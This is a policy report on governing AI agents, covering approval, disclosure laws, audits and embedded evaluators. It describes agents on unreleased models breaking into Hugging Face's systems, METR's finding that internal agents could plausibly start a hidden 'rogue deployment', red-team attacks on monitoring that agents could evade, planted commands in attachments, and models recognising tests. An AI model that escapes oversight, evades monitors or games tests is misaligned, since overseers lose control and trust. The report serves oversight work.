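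Releasing before approval is more defensible for software than for hip implants, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. But withdrawal disrupts firms that rely on the model. A firm whose invoice agent ran only on Fable 5 would have had about 120,000 unpaid invoices by the end of June's 12-working-day suspension. Its change control plan should have included a tested backup model. Withdrawal also comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe, and it is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone may have a copy.

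The case for approval is therefore strongest for frontier models that could help cause irreversible harm. A reasonable start would be a waiting period of about 30 days, during which a regulator could object on listed grounds and extend the deadline once. For the invoice agent, the burden of regulatory approval would probably outweigh the benefit. A spending cap and a tested change plan would address the agent's main risks without a monthly queue for approval.

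### Agents that a company never releases

A rule about public release does not apply to an agent that a developer uses only internally. Such an agent may have access to the company's code, computing power and unreleased models, and may be more capable than anything on sale. Shelving a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not by itself stop staff from using it.

Aircraft and drug regulators intervene earlier, long before there is a product to sell. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission before a prototype's first flight, and a drug company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug in humans. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to notify the regulator before they first give a new model access to their internal systems.

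OpenAI and Anthropic propose periodic checks instead. OpenAI wants certified outside assessors to examine highly capable internal deployments, while Anthropic wants developers to include substantially riskier internal models in a public report at least every six months. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes a suggestion to assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. Even on that schedule, a model that entered internal use the day after an assessment could operate for three months before an outsider examined it.

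## Mandatory disclosure of capabilities and limits

Auditors and regulators can judge an agent only by what they can see of it, and customers usually see much less. Disclosure rules determine what a company must reveal, in what form and to whom. California already requires developers of frontier models to publish reports, and New York will from January 2027. These reports describe models rather than the agents built on them, so a firm may learn little from them about an agent it plans to connect to its bank account.

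### What a disclosure could contain

The table shows what the seller of the invoice agent might disclose. The figures are invented.

| Item | Example | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pays invoices in English and German that match an order; cannot handle credit notes | Public |
| Known failures | Misreads the currency on some scanned invoices, the cause of four of its six test errors | Public, with sample cases for customers |
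| Autonomy | Level 4; waits for a clerk's consent above €5,000 | Public |
| Tools and permissions | Needs the mailbox, the order records and the bank's payment service; works without the power to change bank details | Public, with exact settings for customers |
| Tests | 30,000 past invoices from 40 firms, six errors; the seller's own staff tested version 3.2 | Methods and results for the public; test invoices and raw logs for auditors |
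| Safeguards | Screens attachments for planted commands | General description for the public; success rates of particular attacks for auditors and regulators |
| Contact for incidents | A phone line, open at all hours, whose staff can suspend the agent | Public |

The entry on tests needs the most detail. Without the number of invoices and the version tested, a buyer cannot tell how much a low error count proves or whether it still applies.

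The seller knows which permissions its agent can use, but only the firm knows which ones it has granted. The firm therefore needs its own record, which its bank, insurer or auditor could ask to see.

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring such a document for some agents. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and the human oversight the system needs. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so its seller can leave all of this out.

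### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Developers disclose little about the safety of their agents when no law requires it. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents. From 95 candidates, they selected general-purpose products that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and change things outside the chat window. Each product also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and important by some measure, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list had 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

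Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, a total of 1,350 entries. The fields include the agent's price, its memory, which actions need approval and how to stop it. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which made the entries easier to compare, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but the researchers received only four responses with substantive comments, out of the 30 they had hoped for.

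Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries. Information was missing most often for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Only five of the 30 products had published results from internal safety tests and three had documented tests by outsiders, while nine had published scores on tests of ability. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one.

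These figures count products, and some companies have several in the Index, so the share of developers that disclose safety tests may differ. A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public information, and the developer may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers did not test the agents, so they could not check whether a documented stop button works. For many business platforms, they could not determine whether a customer can monitor a single run.

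The Index leaves out agents that companies use only internally and specialised agents, which would probably include the invoice agent. It describes the market on 31 December 2025, and some developers will have published more since. The Index also gives two different counts of agent-specific system cards, four in the main findings and two in a case study. A disclosure law would have to define the term.

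### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. The first is a safety framework, which only large developers must publish. According to the text in AGORA, it must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

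The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains this information.

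Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the public transparency reports with similar disclosures under the EU AI Act, which go directly to regulators.

SB 53 bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must summarise its tests but can choose which to run.

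The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these duties but requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The resulting register of companies would help an investigator contact a developer, but it contains nothing about what a model or agent can do.

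Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can also make rules. It might use this power to define "in detail", which would give New York a definition that California lacks.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so there is little official evidence on how well the law works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. In November 2026, the report still listed how detailed frameworks should be among the choices facing California, and concluded that the state needed a stronger system for evaluating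 models.

A dispute in February 2026 showed why the level of detail matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because the framework was published, an outside group could spot a possible violation, but the wording could be read either way.

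The law's critics had expected problems with enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, since large developers must also summarise their test results, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to confirm them.

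### What a model report leaves out

The software company that sells the invoice agent would not have to publish anything under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

The firm could still read the model developer's report, which would cover the languages the model supports, its intended uses and whether it might help someone build a weapon. The report would not include the agent's error rate on invoices, which payments need a clerk's consent or what the agent can do with the bank account.

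Model reports are more informative when the same company makes the model and the agent. For test results on Claude Code, the Index refers to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agent misuse and reports the results of an outside test of attacks on tool use. But Claude Code users can choose among several models and set the agent to ask before each step or to approve its own actions, so results for one model and one group of settings may not apply to the others.

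Developers can use agents internally without any public reporting, because the duty to publish starts when they make a model available to others. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on models that OpenAI was still testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). SB 53 does not require a public transparency report on a model at that stage.

### Bills to register or inventory agents

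Two bills introduced in Congress after the attack deal with agents directly. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let consumers use agents from outside companies on large online platforms. It would also create a federal registry of trusted agents, as the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced on 21 July.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, shows how the registry could work. An agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used a platform's special interface for agents. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complied with the law, and the FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could apparently operate for almost six months with only its provider's statement of compliance.

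Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers, which would give providers a strong reason to register. The FTC would deregister providers that broke their duties to users. Agents would also have to record their actions in real time and show users the record on request, so that users could check what an agent had bought.

The draft does not specify what a provider must disclose about an agent's abilities, test results or failures. Unless the FTC added such requirements, the registry would mainly identify the company behind an agent. It would also cover only platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so an invoice agent that worked in a firm's own accounting system would not be covered.

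Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced also does not address agents that control a person's browser and use a website as if they were that person. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied gave websites the same technical identification as an ordinary browser, so the registry could miss some of the agents that are hardest to recognise.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is meant to help organisations keep track of agents on their own networks. It would give NIST a year to write standards, including a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Organisations would also verify who built and who operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word, according to the Office of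 Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations but mandatory for federal agencies and contractors.

An inventory would record the permissions the firm has granted to each agent, like the central register that Singapore's framework recommends. But the inventory would stay inside the firm, so it would not help other buyers choose an agent. A registry and an inventory would therefore work best together, with the same identifier for each agent in both. Neither bill had become law by December 2026, and Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

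### Drug labels

Medicine has decades of experience with mandatory disclosure. In the United States, the full label of a prescription drug is written for doctors, and since 2006 the FDA has required a standard format for new drugs. The label starts with about half a page of highlights, followed by up to 17 numbered sections on topics such as uses, doses, warnings, side effects and clinical studies. A doctor can find out which patients must not take a drug in section 4 of any label in this format. The FDA approves the text, and the maker must update it when new risks appear. Makers also submit labels as structured data, which software can search and compare.

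A standard label would let the invoice firm compare two agents' error rates without reading two long system cards. The seller would have to update the label with every new version of the agent. The FDA's review would be harder to copy. The agency checks a drug label against the maker's trial data, but a buyer would have to trust an agent's label unless an auditor had seen the tests behind it.

### Clinical trial registration

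A label is only as reliable as the evidence available to the people who write it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with the reports in medical journals. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if the results were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

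A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most clinical trials beyond the first phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Because sponsors register a trial before they know how it will turn out, anyone can later see if its results are missing.

Many sponsors missed the deadline. Anderson and colleagues found that only 13% of the trials likely to be covered had reported within a year (*Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2015). Clearer rules took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre then found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all (*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). In 2022, the US health department's inspector general checked 72 trials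 funded by the National Institutes of Health and found late or missing results for 37. The three groups of trials are too different to show a precise trend, but a legal duty alone did not produce full compliance.

The largest early improvement in trial registration came in 2005, when leading medical journals stopped accepting new trials that had not been registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Researchers wanted to publish, and editors could reject unregistered trials without going to court.

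Experienced staff also seem to help. DeVito and colleagues found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and that sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Public pressure also worked. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported results for only 11% of their due trials on the EU's register, and they launched a website naming each sponsor and its missing results. Reporting by British universities improved sharply after a British parliamentary committee took up the issue. By contrast, the FDA did not issue its first formal notice for missing results until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress authorised penalties.

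For agents, the equivalent would be a public list where developers would have to register safety tests before running them. Developers test their models constantly, so the duty should cover only the final tests before a release. An automatic tracker could list every company with overdue results. Banks, cloud marketplaces and government buyers could do what the journal editors did and refuse to connect or buy an agent without a complete report. This would probably have more effect than a fine that a regulator seldom imposes.

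### Unread reports, flattering tests and secrets

The most common objection to disclosure is that nobody reads it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of the students missed the clause. An accounts clerk is unlikely to read a system card of a hundred pages or more any more carefully.

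But a disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. Staufer and colleagues turned scattered documents into a table that any buyer can consult, and DeVito and colleagues were able to check thousands of trials because the registry's records had a standard format. Software could read an agent's disclosure too. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 products in the Index that signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they came from. If the invoice agent signed its requests, the bank's software could look up its disclosure and refuse a payment from a version the seller had never tested.

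Companies can also choose tests on which their agents do well. The invoice agent's seller could report 30,000 easy invoices and leave out the badly scanned ones. Advance registration makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found misreported outcomes in 58. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a few common tests with secret questions, which developers could supplement with their own. Even an honestly reported result may mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested.

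The objection about secrecy is stronger. If a seller published that commands hidden in scanned images succeed once in 200 attempts, thieves would know where to start. Yet the firm has to know that attachments are a weak point, or it may not cap payments to new accounts. The seller could warn the public about the weakness, give auditors the working attack and publish the details after fixing the flaw. Many companies already have a channel for such reports, as 18 of the 30 products in the Index had a bug bounty or another vulnerability disclosure programme.

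Rivals could also learn from detailed reports. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets and security details but require them to describe what they removed, explain why and keep the original for five years. Public safety protocols are "often in redacted form" elsewhere too, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The weakness in both state laws is that the developer decides what to remove, and no outsider routinely compares the published version with the original.

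Drug regulation handles this better by giving the FDA the detailed trial data and the public the label and a summary of the results. A similar rule for agents would send the unredacted report to a regulator or auditor, who could challenge excessive redactions. Hackers would target whoever held these reports, so working attacks should be shared only with the few people who need them to repeat the tests.

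## How an independent audit is carried out

An independent auditor can read what a developer removes from its public reports and check whether what it does publish is true. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In December 2026, such audits were still voluntary for American developers, who had a large say in what the auditor could see and publish.

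### Three jobs called an audit

The simplest audit is a compliance check, in which the auditor compares what a company did with what the law or its own documents required. Suppose the invoice agent's seller has promised to test every new version on 30,000 invoices. The auditor needs the written promise, a list of releases, the test records and interviews with the staff who approved each release. If version 3.2 has no test record, the seller broke its promise, and the auditor can tell this without running the agent.

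In a direct test, the auditor runs the agent, for instance by sending it new invoices with planted commands. The auditor needs the version that customers use, with the same tools and settings, and complete logs of every run. A direct test can reveal faults the company missed, but it provides little evidence of how carefully the company will test its next version.

The third job is to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor needs evidence from the other two jobs, an account of how harm could happen, an estimate of its size, and a limit that someone has set. An auditor might calculate that fraud through changed account numbers could cost the invoice firm €100,000. The firm can decide whether that is too much, because it would lose the money. If an agent could help attack a power grid, the public bears the risk, so a legislature or regulator should set the limit.

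*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. Much of what people call auditing is narrower. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. A buyer who hears that an agent has passed an audit should ask whether the auditor verified the developer's claims, evaluated its systems and practices against standards, or did something narrower.

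### From scope to publication

Suppose a frontier developer builds the invoice agent on its own model and invites an auditor to examine the company. The developer and the auditor first agree on the scope. Their most important decision is whether to include agents that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the main product is well controlled but misses an internal tool with wider permissions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

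The auditor also needs criteria to judge against. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough for frontier AI, so auditors have to combine laws, industry practice and the developer's own promises. Whoever writes the criteria can largely determine the result. If the developer promised only to "consider" attacks through attachments, it could pass by producing the minutes of one meeting where they were discussed. The auditor should also set the pass marks before testing starts.

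An auditor needs access to documents, staff, logs and models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For logs, the most important question is who picks the sample, because a developer can leave out logs that show problems. The auditor also needs unreleased models and a version without safeguards, to see what the agent could do if the safeguards failed. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* mentions that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, although the key worked only for public models. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw negative conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

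What the auditor counts as a failure strongly affects the test results. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. Similarly, an auditor that accepts late payments as correct will report a lower error rate for the invoice agent than one that rejects them. The auditor should make these decisions itself and check that the tested version matches the one on sale. The developer should agree not to keep the test questions or train on them.

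Whether an audit's findings are accurate depends on how far the auditor generalises from the records it reads. For example, if it reads 100 of a developer's 2,000 update records, chosen at random, and finds a completed safety check in each, up to about 3% of all the records, or 60, could lack one (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). The auditor can report that it found no missing checks in the sample, but it doesn't have enough evidence to say that the developer checks every update.

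The developer then reads a draft of the report. It should be able to correct errors and supply evidence the auditor missed, and the auditor should record the developer's objections. Developers also want time to fix problems before publication, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. The delay is sensible for a flaw that thieves could exploit, as long as the final report still describes the original fault. Otherwise, a developer that repaired ten serious faults the week before publication would look the same as one that had none.

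The most important issue at publication is who has final approval of the text. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. A company with that power can block an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues accept redactions in the public version but want the company's board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report.

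### The four assurance levels

An audit can take three weeks or several years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last column of the table shows whether an auditor at each level would discover that the developer had secretly trained another model. The costs are the researchers' rough estimates.

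| Level | Time and cost | Access | Would it reveal a secret training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through its usual interface, some internal documents, key staff | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, staff from several departments | No |
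| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Yes, if it was large and the records of computing use are sound |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Yes, even if it was fairly small |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements as true. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares written procedures with what staff actually do, so it can catch carelessness and selective reporting. It still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor largely drops that assumption. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined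 and well-funded cheat, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels measure confidence, not safety, so an auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Like Level A for aircraft software, the levels describe how rigorous the work was and do not give an error rate.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

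### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

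The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets that definition, whichever is later. Most of the Act takes effect a year earlier, but the duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have little history under the Illinois rules to examine.

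The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out their duties
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

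The lead auditor must sign the report. Because the section requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check for failures to follow it as well as for missing documents. The section also covers the public reports on new models and the regular summaries of risks from internal use. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so the audit does not cover it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include staff interviews or use of an unreleased model, and an auditor without these would struggle to get beyond AAL-1.

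Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials may ask to see the report itself, but the developer can redact that version too. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public might wait until late 2028 or later for the first results.

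The Illinois Act requires a compliance check. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The Act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI. One auditor might spend three weeks reading documents and another six months interviewing staff, and both could argue that they had met the requirement. Still, the auditor will be able to compare a developer's public documents with the originals, which no outsider does routinely under the California and New York laws.

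### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR went beyond a compliance check in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR examined whether agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm intentionally. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

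METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to METR's announcement as quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The word "plausibly" is cautious, and readers cannot see all the evidence behind it. But a single assessor examined four rival companies from the inside, which none of them could have done itself. It also studied internal agents two months before such agents broke into Hugging Face. METR ran a second round from August to October.

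METR has also tested the software that companies use to watch their internal agents for misbehaviour. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and later two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A compliance check would probably have missed them, since a company can install the monitoring it promised without noticing that an agent could evade it.

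### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

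Anthropic used this power heavily in METR's study of AI-assisted research to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Access also has limited value if evaluators lack skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

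OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

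Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will study whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them.

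| Arrangement | Access | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Most capable internal models and some non-public information at four companies | February to March 2026 | Each company approved the non-public evidence |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact some information but has no veto |
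| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo may explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Models that OpenAI had not yet released were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and if Transluce found a similar danger in such a model during its pilot, it could not tell the public. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the decision would stay within OpenAI's organisation.

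### Bank examiners and model validators

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. By law, the examiners may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot send them away, and the OCC can order it to change its practices.

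METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close ties to Anthropic and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges is right about authority, because an assessor that depends on an invitation can discover and publicise a danger but cannot make the company act.

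Bank examiners have a right of entry, but their reports are confidential, so depositors never see them. Legal powers are also of little use if the regulator is slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An AI regulator would do better to combine the examiners' right of entry with METR's right to publish, and to set deadlines for fixing serious faults.

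Banks also check the models they use to estimate risks or decide on loans, a practice known as model validation. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, SR 11-7, that called for people who had not built the model to examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. These people could be bank employees, which made them less independent than an outside auditor, but they needed enough skill and influence to challenge the model's builders.

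SR 11-7 also expected banks to validate models they had bought, using their own data. This is a useful precedent for AI agents because it makes a model's user responsible for checking that the model works in their own business. At the invoice firm, someone who did not set up the agent could compare a sample of its payments with the original orders every month.

### What an audit cannot show

Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other developers' systems, and Illinois audits only large frontier developers. An audit under either approach would not cover the permissions the invoice firm gives its agent. For example, the developer's auditor might find that the agent drafts payments accurately, and the firm might then let it change suppliers' bank details. The audit would still be correct about the agent it examined, but it would provide no evidence about how the agent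 behaves with the added permission.

Testing every possible setup is impractical. An agent with ten permissions that a customer can switch on or off has 1,024 combinations. Testing each one on 30,000 invoices would take almost 31 million tests, not counting variations in the agent's instructions or the customer's other software. The auditor can more realistically test a few common setups and list them in its report, so that a firm can see whether its own is among them.

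Updates can also make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change. An annual audit, as in Illinois, suits matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but is a poor guide to an agent whose model changes every four weeks.

People may also expect too much from a clean report. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. At the two lower levels, an AI auditor cannot rule out fraud either. An auditor's opinion is also less credible if the company can easily replace the auditor.

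The firm can fill part of the gap with a small audit of its own. In a day or so, an outside accountant or security tester could list the agent's accounts and permissions, try to change a supplier's bank details from the agent's account, and check that the bank enforces the €20,000 cap on payments to new or changed accounts. This would test the controls that limit the firm's losses if the model deceived someone, but it would not reveal whether the model might do so.

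## Who appoints, pays and supervises auditors

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the client if its report is damaging. This conflict contributed to major failures in accounting, credit ratings and medical devices. An experiment in India showed that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the audited company assigns and pays them. As of December 2026, the American laws and bills on AI audits still let developers choose their auditors.

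Suppose the seller of the invoice agent pays an auditor €100,000 a year, and the auditor finds that the agent pays one in 50 forged invoices. If the auditor reports that figure, the seller can hire a more lenient auditor next year. The auditor can keep the contract without lying by testing fewer forgeries, accepting the seller's explanation or calling the fault minor. The firms that buy the agent would prefer the harsher report, but they don't pay for the audit and may never find out what the auditor left out.

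### Enron, mortgage ratings and breast implants

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They kept Enron as a client, noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year. A month later, after Enron complained about an Andersen expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters. In November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audits, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

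A large audit firm can look independent of a client while the people doing the audit are not. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on them far more. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which advises lawmakers on AI, cites Andersen's collapse to show how much an auditor stakes on its reputation, but that risk had not made Andersen strict.

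Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The conflict of interest contributed to the mistaken ratings, as did models that underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country.

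In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine the credit rating agencies every year. It also asked the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign an agency to each security. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never introduced the system, so issuers still choose who rates them.

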